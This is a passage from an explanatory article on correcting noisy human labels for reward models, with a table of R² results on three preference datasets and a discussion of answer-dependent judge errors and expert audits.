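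They tested it on three datasets that label single answers, for example as "helpful" or "unhelpful". They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

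| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Separate flip rates for each answer | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

When Pan and colleagues used a single flip rate, 46% of the improvement disappeared on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. This agrees with the tax-law and cookery calculation, although using a single rate also meant assuming that errors were equally common in both directions, which may explain part of the loss. The clean sample helped less, since one method came fairly close without it. They introduced the errors using another reward model's predictions, so the flip rates were probably easier to learn from the text than real raters' flip rates. The experiment doesn't show whether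 margins became equal across topics.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Error rates can mislead when mistakes are more common on some kinds of answer than others. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of an AI system is actually 2 percentage points better. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a correct answer from the new version, the new version appears 0.25 points worse. Correcting both versions with the same error rates would change the size of this difference but not its sign.

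Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found such errors in data on 35,618 job postings. A language model labelled each posting as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost all correct, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. As a result, the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs was about 9% instead of 15%. When the same number of remote jobs were chosen at random to be missed instead, the bias fell by two thirds, so which jobs the model missed mattered more than how many.

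Raters may make the same kind of mistake when they overlook errors in fluent answers. Auditing only answers with reported errors would miss these overlooked errors, so experts must also check answers that raters accepted.

Farahat's correction uses the differences between careful and original labels instead of error rates. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer in 60% of all pairs. In a random sample of 400 pairs, raters preferred it in 61% and experts preferred it in 50%. Subtracting this 11-point difference from 60% gives a corrected share of 49%. The calculation is valid no matter which votes were wrong or why. If raters and experts disagreed on 30% of the sampled pairs, the result has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

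The experts should not see the original votes or the reward model's scores, because these could influence their judgement. In the job data, a reader's labels seemed to follow pay more closely when the salary was visible, although the evidence was not conclusive.

An audit may also stop being valid after further training. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one AI agent may be wrong for another. Similarly, if training makes a model's answers more fluent, raters may overlook more errors than they did in the audited sample, so developers would need to audit the new answers.

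Even a perfect audit only measures how much the raters' votes differ from the experts' judgement. The difference is mostly rater error on tax law, where experts can check an answer against the statute. But correcting votes on the tone of a condolence letter to match the experts would replace the raters' preferences with those of a few professionals.
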